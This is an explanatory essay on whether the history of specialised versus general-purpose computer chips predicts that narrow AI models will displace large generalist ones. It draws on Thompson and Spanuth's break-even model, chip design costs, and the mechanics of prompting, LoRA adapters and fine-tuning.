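# Where the comparison with computer chips fails for general and specialised AI

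## What does the comparison with chips claim about AI?

A chip designed for one kind of calculation usually does that calculation faster, and with less electricity, than a chip that can run any program. Some engineers and business writers expect artificial intelligence to develop the same way. They expect small models that each do one job to take over most of the work from large models, such as those behind ChatGPT, that attempt almost any request. The strength of this analogy depends on whether the conditions that let specialised chips succeed also hold for AI models.

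Several arguments about AI risk rest on the assumption that one very general system could outperform narrow systems at most tasks and so gain a great deal of economic or strategic power. That assumption would be harder to defend if narrow systems kept outperforming general ones at the tasks they were built for, as specialised chips tend to.

### What generality costs in a chip

A central processing unit (CPU) runs the ordinary programs on a laptop or phone. It is a universal chip because, with the right program, it can sort a list, play a film or control a printer. The CPU receives a program as a long sequence of simple instructions. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) describes five stages for processing each instruction: fetch it, decode it, execute it, access memory and write back the result. When the instruction is to add two numbers, the addition happens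 only in the execute stage.

Other circuits exist because the designers cannot know which program will run. A branch predictor guesses which way a program will turn at each fork, so that the chip can start early on the instructions that probably come next. Caches are small, fast memories that keep recent data close to the core, because the core can finish an operation in about one nanosecond while a trip to main memory takes about a hundred. These parts are useful when the work is unpredictable. In a long run of identical multiplications, much of this circuitry takes up silicon, power and time without adding to the result. In DatacenterDynamics' *The CPU's role in generative AI*, a designer says more bluntly that any block on the chip "is stealing area".

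A graphics processing unit (GPU) falls somewhere between a universal and a specialised chip. Graphics work applies the same calculation to millions of pixels, so GPU designers let one instruction drive many arithmetic units at once, and the chip fetches and decodes that instruction only once for the whole group. Neural networks also consist largely of one calculation repeated, so researchers adopted GPUs for them. MLSysBook's *AI Acceleration* records an early breakthrough in 2012, when researchers used GPUs to train the network AlexNet. GPUs remain programmable, and *Evaluation of Domain-Specific Architectures for General-Purpose Applications in Apple Silicon* (2025) describes their spread from graphics into many fields of science.

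An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is even more specialised. Its designers settle on a narrow purpose beforehand and leave out most of what other purposes would need. The usual example in AI is Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), designed around matrix multiplication, the operation that dominates neural networks. According to MLSysBook, it performs more operations per watt than CPUs or GPUs when running a trained network. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that such chips have the advantage at scale on stable, high-volume work, but lists inflexibility and dependence on one vendor's software among their drawbacks. It also predicts that systems for large models will combine several kinds of chip, so even in hardware the evidence doesn't simply favour specialised designs over general ones.

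### Weights, training and inference

A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers called weights. One unit of a network might take two inputs, 2 and 3, multiply them by weights of 0.5 and −1, and add the products to get 1 − 3 = −2. The result then goes to other units, usually after a small further transformation. A large language model, a network that produces text, has billions of weights.

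Training sets the weights. A training program repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures how far its output is from the desired output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Inference happens afterwards, when someone asks the trained network a question, and it leaves the weights unchanged. A language model produces its answer in tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word, and the computer runs the network again for each one. In the simplest design, it uses every weight for every token, so a network with 70 billion weights needs about ten times as many multiplications per token as one with 7 billion, which is much of the case for small models.

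A generalist model is one trained network that people use for many unrelated tasks. A specialist model serves one task or a narrow field. Its developers can train it from scratch on data from that field, continue training an existing network on such data (fine-tuning), or train a small network on the outputs of a larger one (distillation). Being small and being specialist are separate properties, though advocates often treat them as the same. A network with 7 billion weights may well be a generalist, but a weaker one than a larger network.

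### GPT-4 as a CPU, Code Llama as an accelerator

Luis Ceze, a professor at the University of Washington, made the comparison very plainly in *Specialized models*, a guest article for VentureBeat. The article is undated but appeared around the end of 2023 or the start of 2024. A techopslabs blog post, also titled *Specialized models* (2024), linked to it in January 2024. Ceze signed the article as chief executive of OctoML, a name the company dropped that same month, according to BigDATAwire's *People to Watch 2024* (2024).

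Ceze compares GPT-4, OpenAI's large generalist model of 2023, to a CPU. He finds its range impressive but argues that it requires a huge number of weights (rumoured to be in the trillions), with the computing and memory traffic they entail for every answer. He compares Code Llama, Meta's family of models for programming, to an accelerator, and credits it with good and "potentially even better" accuracy at a much lower cost. He adds Llama-2-7B for jobs such as picking names out of a text, and mentions Mistral and Zephyr as capable smaller models. He predicts that companies will use many simple models for most tasks and keep the large ones for work that needs them, much as a modern computer pairs a CPU with GPUs. He gives a physical reason for this, that "Simpler operations demand fewer electrons".

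The appeal to physics supports only part of the comparison. An ASIC uses less energy for each multiplication because its designers have removed most of the fetching, decoding and guessing around it. A small model can run on the same GPU as a large one, with the same sort of operations, and saves energy only by needing fewer of them. The disputed question is whether a narrow model with fewer weights can give answers as good as those of a large general one, and physics does not settle it.

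Of Ceze's examples, Llama-2-7B, Mistral and Zephyr are small generalists, so their low cost is evidence that smaller models are cheaper, but little evidence that specialised ones are. Code Llama is the only real specialist in the list. In the paper that introduced it, *Open Foundation Models for Code*, a 7-billion-weight Python version scored higher than the 70-billion-weight Llama 2, a generalist, on two standard sets of programming problems. But Meta made Code Llama by modifying Llama 2, whereas nobody makes an ASIC by modifying a finished CPU. The example is also dated, since Meta archived the Code Llama repository in 2025, as Real Python's *Code Llama* notes, and has since relied on both general Llama models and the coding-focused Muse line for coding.

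Ceze also had a commercial interest in the argument. At a Boston conference in 2023, he recalled that OctoML had started by making models run more efficiently. That November, the company launched a service for running Llama 2, Code Llama and Mistral models, nearly the same list as in his article. In the press release, which Datanami (2023) carried, he objected to the "inefficient, costly mega-model" as the answer to every need. GeekWire's *Chip giant Nvidia acquires OctoAI* reports that Nvidia, the dominant maker of GPUs, later bought the company. Ceze's argument may still be right, but his commercial interest is a reason to want measurements, and the article offers none.

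The comparison is still in use. In June 2026 Lin and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University's graduate school in Shenzhen, based a scheme for AI systems on it. They compare the language model to a CPU, because both do general-purpose work, and compare GPT-4, Claude and LLaMA to rival processor designs. Their paper is conceptual and reports no new experiments, and they warn that "resembles" does not imply "is".

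Other writers reach Ceze's conclusion without comparing AI to chips. Bosch (2026), in *The case for small*, says that small models cost a fifth to a twentieth as much to run as frontier models, the most capable generalists, for equal quality on a task, but he names no source. In TechRadar's *Building the case for specialized AI*, the founder of New Gradient, a firm that builds specialised AI, starts from Adam Smith's observation that workers with narrow tasks produce more than generalists. Kobsik (2026) reports in *Microsoft AI bets on cheap specialist models instead of chasing the frontier* that Microsoft's AI division trains compact models for single fields, although its cybersecurity system still passes hard tasks to OpenAI's models. Bosch and Ceze both keep frontier models for open-ended work, so their claim concerns the bulk of routine tasks. None of these writers gives nearly enough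 support for the stronger claim that specialists will beat generalists wherever the two compete.

### A network is software

A chip is a physical object, whereas a network is a file of weights, with instructions for combining them, that runs on a chip as other software does. A network's nearest counterpart in ordinary computing may therefore be a program. An operator can run a general network and then a specialised one on the same GPU without changing the hardware.

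Hardware can become more specialised while the models it runs become more general. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) points out that Google specialised the TPU for dense arithmetic on large arrays of numbers, a class of calculation that very many models share, rather than for any particular model. A chip of that kind can serve a general model well, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* lists training and inference at scale as its main use. Specialised hardware has therefore helped to make general models cheaper to run, and anyone who cites the TPU as a precedent for narrow models has to explain why it supports them.

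Even people who like the analogy disagree about where the network belongs in it. In 2023, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described language models as the "kernel process" of a new operating system, the core program that manages everything else on a machine. Lin and colleagues list other proposals, including a "probabilistic CPU" and a "reasoning kernel", and try to settle the disagreement by dividing the system into a model that generates and conventional software that schedules and controls. This division may help someone designing such a system, but it leaves open whether one large model or many narrow ones should do the generating.

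Comparing a network to a program is also flawed. Ordinary software skips the code it does not need, so a spreadsheet with four hundred functions does hardly more work to add up a column than one with ten. A network of the simplest design uses all its weights for every token, and in this respect it is more like a chip whose spare circuits keep drawing power. The difference in level between chips and networks therefore does not rule out the comparison, but each reason why specialised chips win needs a separate check against networks.

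### Four premises

The inference from chips to models relies on four premises.

1. *A design cannot change after manufacture.* The circuits of an ASIC stay as the factory made them, and if the task moves on, the chip is scrap or close to it. The counterpart in a network would be weights that nobody could alter once training ended. Code Llama is already awkward for this premise, since Meta produced it by altering a finished network.

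2. *The maker must spread a large fixed cost over many units.* A chip company pays for design, testing and the preparation of the factory before it sells anything; engineers call this non-recurring engineering cost. Each further chip then adds a marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. The break-even volume is the number of units above which the savings from specialising repay the fixed cost. For a network the fixed cost would be the collection of data, the training run and the testing. What to count as a unit is less obvious. Another copy of the file costs almost nothing, while another answer costs electricity and chip time, so the natural thing to count is answers.

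3. *Generality imposes an overhead on every operation.* In a CPU the overhead is the machinery around the arithmetic. In a network it would be the weights that a task does not need but that the computer reads and multiplies all the same, such as whatever a model has stored about medieval poetry when the question concerns a tax form. New Gradient's founder, writing in TechRadar, describes specialisation as removing everything that does not serve the goal. Two things could spoil the parallel. Developers can build networks that use only part of their weights for each token, and *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* counts this kind of sparsity among the software methods that cut the cost per token without new hardware. And training on apparently unrelated material may improve the answer about the tax form, in which case some of the supposed overhead is doing useful work.

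4. *The general product improves too slowly to erase the specialist's lead.* A specialised chip repays its designers only if universal chips do not catch up first. The counterpart in AI is the interval between one generation of generalists and the next, set against the working life of a specialist. Even chips do not always satisfy this premise. Wittich, of the processor maker Ampere, told DatacenterDynamics that AI functions which were "very specialized years ago" eventually become general-purpose, as CPU makers build them into their own designs.

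Some of these premises favour the specialist and others count against it. The overhead of generality gives the specialist its advantage, and slow progress in the general product preserves it. Unchangeable designs and high fixed costs are handicaps, which is why an ASIC suits only stable, high-volume work. If networks don't have those handicaps, specialist models should appear where a specialised chip would never be profitable. But generalists would benefit too, because a developer who can retrain a general network can turn it into a specialist when the need arises. The two are then no longer rival products in the way that a CPU and an ASIC are.

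## What decides whether a general or a specialised chip wins?

For chips, the outcome depends mainly on the fixed cost of a specialised design and the pace at which universal chips improve, which are two of the four premises. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) combines the two in a simple model to explain why some computer users were abandoning the processors that nearly everyone had shared for decades.

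### The buyer's choice as an equation

A buyer with a fixed sum to spend on computing for one application could buy either one specialised chip or a series of cheaper universal chips, each better than the one before. The buyer wants whichever does more computing in total.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Ps | performance of the specialised chip | constant |
| Pu | performance of the universal chip at the start | grows at rate λ |
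| λ | yearly improvement of universal chips, per dollar | 48% or 8% |
| r | the same rate for continuous growth, ln(1 + λ) | 0.39 or 0.077 |
| m | years for which a buyer keeps each universal chip | 4 |
| T | years of universal chips that the price of one specialised chip would buy | follows from the rest |
| TFC | total fixed cost of the specialised chip | $30 million |
| κ | variable cost of making one chip of either kind | $50 |
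| N | number of specialised chips made | the unknown |

Over T years the specialised chip delivers Ps × T of computing. The universal series starts at Pu and grows exponentially, so it delivers Pu × (e^(rT) − 1)/r, the area under its growth curve. The specialised chip is the better purchase if its total is at least as large. Dividing both totals by Pu × T gives the condition:

Ps/Pu ≥ (e^(rT) − 1)/(rT)

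The left side is the speed-up from specialising. The right side is the average performance of the universal series over the period, divided by its starting performance.

T comes from the prices. If a specialised chip costs three times as much as a universal one, the same money would buy three universal chips in succession, which is twelve years of computing when each lasts four. T is therefore m times the ratio of the prices. A universal chip costs κ to make, and its price must also cover a share of its maker's fixed costs. Thompson and Spanuth put that share at another κ, because Intel's fixed and variable costs were roughly equal. A specialised chip costs κ plus its share of the design, TFC/N. If both makers add the same percentage of profit, the profit cancels out:

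T = m × (κ + TFC/N)/(2κ) = (m/2)(1 + TFC/(κN))

Several assumptions simplify the mathematics. Hardware experts told Thompson and Spanuth that the two kinds of chip cost about the same to make, though specialised chips tend to be smaller, which lowers the cost, and come in smaller batches, which raises it. The model also assumes that the specialised chip's performance stays the same, while universal chips improve smoothly instead of in yearly jumps. The basic version leaves out the cost of rewriting software. It also counts computing in the ninth year as worth the same as computing today, although a buyer in a hurry would put more value on the specialised chip's early lead.

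### A worked case

Suppose a specialised chip is ten times as fast as a universal one, and universal chips improve by 48% a year, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' rate for 2000 to 2004. The right side of the condition equals ten when rT is about 3.6, and dividing by r gives a T of about 9.2 years. That is 2.3 replacement periods of four years, so the specialised chip can cost 2.3 times as much as a universal one, or $230 against $100. It costs $50 to make, which leaves $180 per chip to repay the design. Recovering the $30 million design cost therefore takes about 167,000 chips.

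In this case, universal chips match the specialised chip's performance after about six years and then far exceed it. The buyer of the specialised chip gains as much computing in the first six years as he loses in the last three.

The Bureau's rate for 2008 to 2013 was only 8%. A tenfold lead now lasts about thirty years, the buyer can afford to pay nearly twelve times the price of a universal chip, and the break-even volume falls to about 27,000. Thompson and Spanuth repeat the calculation for smaller and larger speed-ups:

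| Speed-up from specialising | Break-even volume at λ = 48% | Break-even volume at λ = 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1,000,000 chips | 81,000 chips |
| 10 times | 167,000 chips | 27,000 chips |
| 100 times | 83,000 chips | 15,000 chips |

(For the twofold case at 8%, the formula gives about 84,000, slightly more than the printed figure.)

In 2000, a company that needed about 83,000 chips could justify designing its own only if the design ran a hundred times faster than the universal chip, but a decade later twice as fast was enough. The table also shows that even enormous speed-ups help little when the universal chip is improving quickly. If it improves at 48% a year, raising the specialised chip's lead from tenfold to a hundredfold only halves the break-even volume, because the universal chip makes up each factor of ten in six years.

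The volumes at 8% are less trustworthy than those at 48%. In the tenfold case T is about 47 years. Nobody would run one chip for that long, and the equation has no term for replacing it sooner. Thompson and Spanuth acknowledge that the rates are also open to argument. On SPECint, a standard test of processor speed, yearly improvement fell from 52% to 22% after 2005, a much milder slowdown than the fall from 48% to 8%. SPECint ignores price, so 22% is not strictly a value of λ, but putting it into the formula gives a break-even volume of about 74,000 for a tenfold speed-up. That is less than half the volume at 48%, so slower improvement still lowers the break-even volume, though by less than the 8% rate implies.

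The cost of rewriting software can matter more than any of these factors. Thompson and Spanuth estimate that rewriting a program for a new kind of chip costs $11 a line. A program of 100,000 lines adds about $1 million to the fixed cost, which hardly changes the result. Microsoft Office, with about 45 million lines, would add about $500 million and raise the number of chips required in the tenfold case from 27,000 to about 470,000. The cost of rewriting also discourages users of a specialised chip from later returning to a general one.

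### Where large speed-ups come from

The speed-up is an input to the model, and many programs would run hardly any faster on a specialised chip. Thompson and Spanuth list four properties that make a calculation suitable: its parts can run at the same time, it repeats in a regular pattern, it accesses memory rarely, and it can use less precise numbers. Neural networks have all four to a useful degree.

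Databases do badly on the first two, which is why no specialised chip for processing transactions has come into wide use despite the huge demand. Customers make transactions at unpredictable moments, and handling them in parallel is risky. If an account held $125 and two requests to withdraw $100 each arrived together, a chip that checked both at once would approve both.

Google's TPU had both the speed-up and the volume. In 2013 the company calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, its neural networks would need twice the data-centre capacity it then had. It spent fifteen months and an estimated tens of millions of dollars on the first TPU, and claimed a gain equal to seven years of ordinary chip progress. Nvidia disputed many of Google's comparisons, saying they used an older GPU. But even a much smaller advantage would have repaid the cost of the design because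 Google needed so many chips.

### From the calculator chip to the universal chip, and back

Early electronic machines were mostly specialised. A radio or television had circuits for one job. Even ENIAC, a 1946 computer that could in theory do any calculation, mainly computed artillery tables, and operators had to rewire it by hand for anything else.

In 1969 the Japanese company Busicom asked the newly founded Intel for a calculator chip. Intel built a universal processor and programmed it to work as a calculator, although it could have built a chip that did nothing else. The result, the Intel 4004 of 1971, was the first commercial chip to contain a universal processor, and customers could use it for a new task by changing the software. Thompson and Spanuth cite an estimate that processors have since become about 400,000 times faster.

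For the next three decades, a specialised design was usually a poor investment, because a better universal chip would soon be on sale. The change was clearest in supercomputers. Many early ones used specialised hardware, but their builders gradually switched to large numbers of universal processors. Progress slowed around 2005, when engineers mostly stopped being able to run smaller transistors faster without overheating the chip. Until 2010 only a handful of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers had specialised processors, but the share of new entrants that had them then rose by about three percentage points a year. In 2018 specialised processors added more computing power to the list than universal ones did.

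The same group of users moved from specialised chips to universal ones and back again within a few decades. The claim that hardware history favours specialisation applies only to the period since around 2005. Under the model, neither type of chip had a permanent advantage, because the advantage depended on how fast universal chips were improving at the time.

### The universal home motor

Electric motors were the opposite case. Around 1917, they were small enough for household appliances but still expensive. A sewing machine with a built-in motor cost $35, or 28% of an average household's monthly income. Hamilton-Beach sold a universal home motor for $11.50, which customers could attach to the hand-powered appliances they already owned.

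Powerful motors stayed expensive, so manufacturers now fit a different motor to each product, from about 4 watts in a hand-held fan to 1,400 in a blender. If sales had paid for steady improvement, the same cheap, powerful motor might have ended up in every appliance. Thompson and Spanuth conclude that the main difference between motors and computers was how fast performance per dollar improved.

The comparison with motors is suggestive, but it is a single case, with no measurements of how fast motors improved. Convenience may partly explain why the general-purpose motor lost. Moving a motor from the sewing machine to the mixer is a chore, whereas switching a computer to another task only requires opening another program. As motors became cheaper, a household could also afford one in each appliance and had no reason to share one between them. A general product can therefore lose because people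 no longer need to economise on it, a possibility the model leaves out.

### How sales pay for progress

In the model λ is a given number, but in a real market it depends on what buyers do. The economists Bresnahan and Trajtenberg described the process in 1992 for general purpose technologies, their term for products with uses in many industries. Early buyers fund research that improves the product, the better product attracts more industries, and their purchases fund the next improvement. Computers began with a few rich customers in defence and space, and this cycle continued for decades.

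The cycle in which sales of universal chips fund better ones can also run backwards. If universal chips improve more slowly, owners keep them longer, and some buyers switch to specialised chips. Lost sales leave less money for the next generation, which then improves even more slowly. Thompson and Spanuth call this the fragmenting cycle, and they present evidence for each part of it. Intel's chief executive said in 2016 that people were replacing their PCs every five or six years instead of every four. The cost of building and developing the most advanced factories was rising by about 13% a year, while the market grew by about 5%. For a time, the remaining manufacturers closed this gap by taking on the customers of those that dropped out. Between 2002 and 2016, the number of companies with a leading-edge factory fell from 25 to four.

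They expected the cycle to divide computing into a fast lane, where users with a suitable calculation and enough demand would get powerful chips of their own, and a slow lane, where others would stay on universal chips that had almost stopped improving. Climate modellers were one example of the slow lane, since they could use specialised hardware in theory but are too few to pay for its design. Small users with similar needs might never pool their demand themselves, although a cloud company can do it for them by building the chip and renting it out.

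### What a new chip costs to design

The $30 million in the model was the price of a design on an older manufacturing process. A leading-edge design cost about $80 million in 2018, and recent estimates are far higher. The industry names each generation of manufacturing by a length in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer processes. Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* gives the consultancy International Business Strategies' estimate of $725 million for a fairly large chip. TrendForce's *TSMC’s 2nm Wafers Rumored to Soar to $30K Per Unit* (2025) repeats the same figure from a Taiwanese newspaper, which credited it to supply-chain sources. The two figures probably have the same origin, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Kowatek's *OpenAI’s secret weapon against Nvidia dependence takes shape* repeats a Reuters report that one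 version of an AI processor could cost up to $500 million, and perhaps twice that with supporting software and hardware.

These estimates are probably too high. IBS first put the cost of a 16nm or 14nm chip at about $310 million and later at $106 million, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost*. A similar correction would reduce its 5nm figure from $542 million to about $280 million. The chip company Innovium built its first product with $150 million of funding. Designers also reuse existing blocks for much of a chip. The totals cover different things, too. The 2nm estimate includes $314 million for software and $154 million for verification, the checking of the design before manufacture, while Thompson and Spanuth treat the rewriting of software as a separate cost. Design has certainly become more expensive since 2018, but by much less than the difference between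 $80 million and $725 million suggests.

A factory prints a chip through a set of masks, which work like stencils, and every design needs its own set. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* puts the cost of a set at just over $1 million for the 28nm process, more than $10 million at 7nm, and nearly $40 million at 3nm. A designer whose chip gains enough from specialisation can use an older process and avoid most of this increase.

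In the model, the break-even volume rises in proportion to TFC/κ. With a fixed cost of $500 million and nothing else changed, the tenfold case at 8% needs about 445,000 chips instead of 27,000. But the largest AI chips cost far more than $50 to make. A 2nm wafer, the disc of silicon from which a factory cuts its chips, costs about $30,000, and fewer than ninety chips of the maximum size fit on it, so each costs at least $350 before any memory. If the competing universal chip costs more in the same proportion, the break-even volume drops to about 64,000. Amazon said in late 2025 that it had deployed more than a million of its Trainium AI chips (Tom's Hardware, *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)*, 2026), so the fixed cost is no longer much of an obstacle for a company of that size.

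Design is also getting faster. According to *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* (Shilov, 2026), OpenAI's first chip, an inference processor named Jalapeño, took nine months to develop. *‘This is how AI should be used’* (Roach, 2026) reports that OpenAI used AI in the design and halved the usual development time. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that story, and a shorter schedule isn't necessarily cheaper. But it does reduce the risk that a chip won't suit the company's models, because the company doesn't have to guess so far ahead what they will need.

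### Has the forecast held?

The forecast has held well for AI data centres and less well for computing as a whole.

Progress in manufacturing has slowed much as Thompson and Spanuth expected. *Defying Moore*, a study of AI chips, reports that the cost of a transistor fell to 62% of its 12nm level at 7nm and 52% at 5nm, but only to 50% at 3nm. For large language models, moving from 12nm to 3nm makes a chip at most 2.9 times faster, compared with the eight times traditionally expected. These figures describe transistors and AI chips, so they don't directly measure λ for universal processors, but they make a return to 48% a year look very unlikely. In the same study, a simulated 12nm chip specialised for neural networks ran them 2.5 times as fast as Nvidia's 7nm A100 GPU, but only 1.4 times as fast as the newer 5nm H100. Nobody has manufactured the simulated chip.

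Companies with high demand and a suitable calculation have behaved as the model predicts. Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all design AI chips, and Martindale (2026) adds Anthropic in *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs*. According to the Tom's Hardware survey of May 2026, servers with custom chips will make up 27.8% of AI server shipments this year, and shipments of such chips will grow by 44.6%, against 16.1% for GPUs. AI chips are also becoming more specialised. The Daily Upside's *In AI Chip Race, Nvidia’s Biggest Customers Become Competitors* reports that Google is splitting its line into separate chips for training and inference.

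Some attempts to build specialised chips have not worked. Microsoft's Maia 100 was reportedly better suited to image processing than to generative AI, and never ran the company's AI services at scale. Tesla spent years on its Dojo chip and then disbanded the team. These companies were at greater risk of their own needs changing before the chip had repaid its cost than of general chips catching up.

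The 2018 paper was too pessimistic about the most advanced manufacturing. Many of the experts whom Thompson and Spanuth interviewed doubted that anyone would find it worthwhile to go beyond 7nm, but Broadcom, which designs custom chips for other companies, announced in February 2026 that it was shipping a 2nm processor. Demand from data centres has so far covered the rising costs. Tom's Hardware's *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab* puts the price of a factory at four times the $7 billion in the 2018 paper.

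Thompson and Spanuth also calculated that, if the trends continued, the leading edge would support only one manufacturer at some point between 2026 and 2032. They meant this as a sign that the trends could not continue, but the industry has come close to having a single leading-edge manufacturer. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC took 70.2% of the revenue from making chips to other companies' designs in the second quarter of 2025, according to Design & Reuse, and it makes the custom AI chips of all the big cloud companies. TechInsights' *The R&D Crisis redux* finds that the research cost of each new process is growing by nearly 30%, with little room left for mergers to absorb it.

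The prediction of a slow lane is harder to judge, because none of these figures covers the climate modellers and other small users who were supposed to fall behind. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have also invested in universal chips, each designing its own CPUs for ordinary cloud work, which the theory of a shrinking market would not predict.

How far computing has fragmented depends partly on whether the GPU counts as a general or a specialised chip. Thompson and Spanuth count it as specialised, and by that definition AI has almost entirely moved off general-purpose chips. But among AI chips, the GPU is the general one. It runs nearly any network, Nvidia sells it across the industry, and those sales pay for the next generation, much as PC sales once did for Intel. Nvidia still holds about 70% of the AI chip market. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips for inference, but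 it is buying millions from Nvidia and uses those to train its most advanced models.

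## Can a trained network be given a new job, as a finished chip cannot?

A company whose needs change after it has built an ASIC usually has to design another one. If it uses a neural network, it can describe the new job in the prompt, the text the network receives with each request. It can also train an adapter, a small set of added weights that leaves the original ones unchanged, or continue training all the original weights, which is called full fine-tuning. The cost rises in that order, but even full fine-tuning is usually far cheaper than a new chip.

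### Instructions and examples in the prompt

Suppose an insurer wants a language model to sort letters into complaints, claims and cancellations. An employee writes a prompt that describes the three categories, includes a few correctly labelled letters, and ends with a letter to be sorted. The model continues the text with a label. Its weights stay the same, and another user can give it a different job a second later.

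Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) measured the effect in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the model got 64.3% right with no examples in the prompt, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several dozen, without any training between those runs.

Prompting has almost no fixed cost, but it raises the marginal cost because the network has to process the instructions with every letter. Sending 2,000 tokens of instructions with each of a million letters adds two billion tokens. Operators can store and reuse part of that work, which reduces the added cost but doesn't eliminate it. A prompt also has a maximum length, and a handful of examples won't teach a network a large body of knowledge that its training left out.

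A CPU takes on new work when someone gives it a new program, so prompting alone doesn't distinguish networks from chips. But nobody can turn a CPU into an ASIC and back again. The closest hardware equivalent is the field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose owner can reconfigure its logic after manufacture. An FPGA is usually slower and less efficient than an ASIC for the same task, so its owner gives up much of the benefit of specialising to be able to reconfigure it. A network doesn't lose speed or efficiency when its weights change.

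### What an adapter adds

A network keeps most of its weights in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The most common type of adapter, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves each matrix W as it is and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + γBA

Here γ is a constant that sets the strength of the change. In the simplest version it equals 1, which leaves W + BA.

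A ten-by-ten multiplication table has a hundred entries, but the twenty numbers along its side and top determine all of them. In the same way, the smallest adapter multiplies a single column, B, by a single row, A, to produce a full-sized table of changes to W. This adapter has rank 1. An adapter of rank 16 adds sixteen such tables together, so it can describe more complicated changes.

Llama 3.1 8B, a generalist model from Meta with 8 billion weights, contains matrices of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. For one of them the count is:

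| What the developer trains | Trainable weights | Share of the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| The whole matrix | 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 | 100% |
| Adapter of rank 1 | 2 × 4,096 = 8,192 | 0.05% |
| Adapter of rank 16 | 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 | 0.8% |
| Adapter of rank 256 | 2 × 4,096 × 256 = 2,097,152 | 12.5% |

B is all zeros at the start of training, so the adapter changes nothing at first. Removing a finished adapter restores the original network exactly.

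The most thorough test of whether a network can learn a new job properly through so few weights is *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025 by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines. They trained models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families with adapters of rank 1 to 512 and compared them with full fine-tuning. For every combination they searched for the best learning rate, the setting that controls how large each adjustment is. LoRA's best rate turned out to be about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so earlier comparisons may have been unfair to LoRA.

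On small and medium-sized collections of example answers, adapters learned as much from each example as full fine-tuning did and performed equally well in the end. Learning slowed when a collection held more information than the adapter could store. Thinking Machines got clearly worse results when it added adapters only to the attention layers, the parts of a network that relate words to each other, even with about the same number of trainable weights. In some settings, adapters also performed less well when each adjustment drew on many examples at once.

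In reinforcement learning, a program rewards the network for correct answers instead of showing it what to write. With this kind of training on mathematical problems, even a rank-1 adapter did as well as full fine-tuning. Schulman and colleagues attribute this to how little information the rewards contain. Each reward marks an answer as right or wrong, which is about one bit. They used roughly 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so the rewards supplied at most about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for all of Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million weights. The network could already do most of the mathematics, and training only had to make it use the successful approaches more often.

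Thinking Machines sells a fine-tuning service that uses LoRA, so outside checks are useful. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* repeated the experiments on Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, with 6,400 examples for the part that trained on example answers. Like the original work, it found that adapters could match full fine-tuning when data were scarce, and it confirmed the tenfold difference in learning rate. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* gives instructions for trying the same thing. The experiments covered following instructions, reasoning and mathematics, for which these models already had a good foundation, so they don't establish that an adapter can teach a model every job.

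### What the change costs

For a matrix W with N rows and N columns, full fine-tuning takes about 3N² multiplications per token: N² to produce the output, N² to pass the error back to earlier layers and N² to work out how to change W. LoRA never changes W, so it avoids the last N² and adds only 6NR for an adapter of rank R. With N at 4,096 and R at 16, LoRA takes 67% as many multiplications as full fine-tuning.

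The saving in memory is larger. During full fine-tuning, the computer stores several extra numbers for each weight, such as running averages of its recent adjustments, often at higher precision than the weight. A common setup uses sixteen bytes per weight, compared with two for inference, so an 8-billion-weight model needs about 128 gigabytes instead of 16, before counting the memory for the examples. Thinking Machines estimates that full fine-tuning usually needs about ten times as many processors as inference, whereas LoRA needs only slightly more than inference.

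The computing needed to give a trained network a new job can cost very little. By a rough calculation, training an adapter for an 8-billion-weight model on 10 million tokens takes about 3.2 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. A modern GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations a second finishes in under a quarter of an hour, and renting one costs a few dollars an hour. Collecting the examples and testing the result will cost far more, but the fixed cost is still tiny beside the $30 million that Thompson and Spanuth assumed for a chip design.

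Adapters are not enough when the new job involves a large body of new material. Meta trained the smaller versions of Code Llama on 500 billion tokens, 50,000 times as many as in the earlier calculation, and changed all the weights. By the same arithmetic, training the 7-billion-weight version would take about 15,000 hours on one GPU and cost tens of thousands of dollars at today's rental prices. A developer can spread those hours over a few hundred GPUs and finish in days. The cost estimate leaves out failed attempts, salaries and the original training of Llama 2, on which Meta built Code Llama.

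### Why operators freeze the weights

Developers make all these changes before they deploy a network, or while they prepare its replacement. Once the network is in use, its weights normally stay fixed. Baseten (2025), a company that runs models for other firms, described today's models as static artifacts that developers retrain from time to time. It wanted something closer to human learning, and considered continuously merging rank-1 adapters into a model on the same GPUs that were processing requests.

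Developers have good reasons to be slow to change a deployed model's weights. If the weights changed after every conversation, test results would soon no longer apply to the model customers were using, and users could spoil the model with bad feedback, on purpose or by accident. A bank or hospital may also have to show which version produced a decision.

Between updates, a deployed network is therefore as fixed as a chip, except that a prompt can alter its behaviour. But its operator can change the network itself by loading a different file, which the owner of an ASIC cannot do.

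### How new training erases old skills

Training also has side effects, because a network uses the same weights for many jobs. Suppose a single unit multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results. Both weights are 1, so it correctly outputs 2 when its inputs are 1 and 1. A developer then trains it to output 3 when the inputs are 1 and 0. The second input is zero, so the second weight doesn't affect the error, and training only raises the first weight, from 1 to 3. The unit now does its new job, but when both inputs are 1, it outputs 4 instead of 2.

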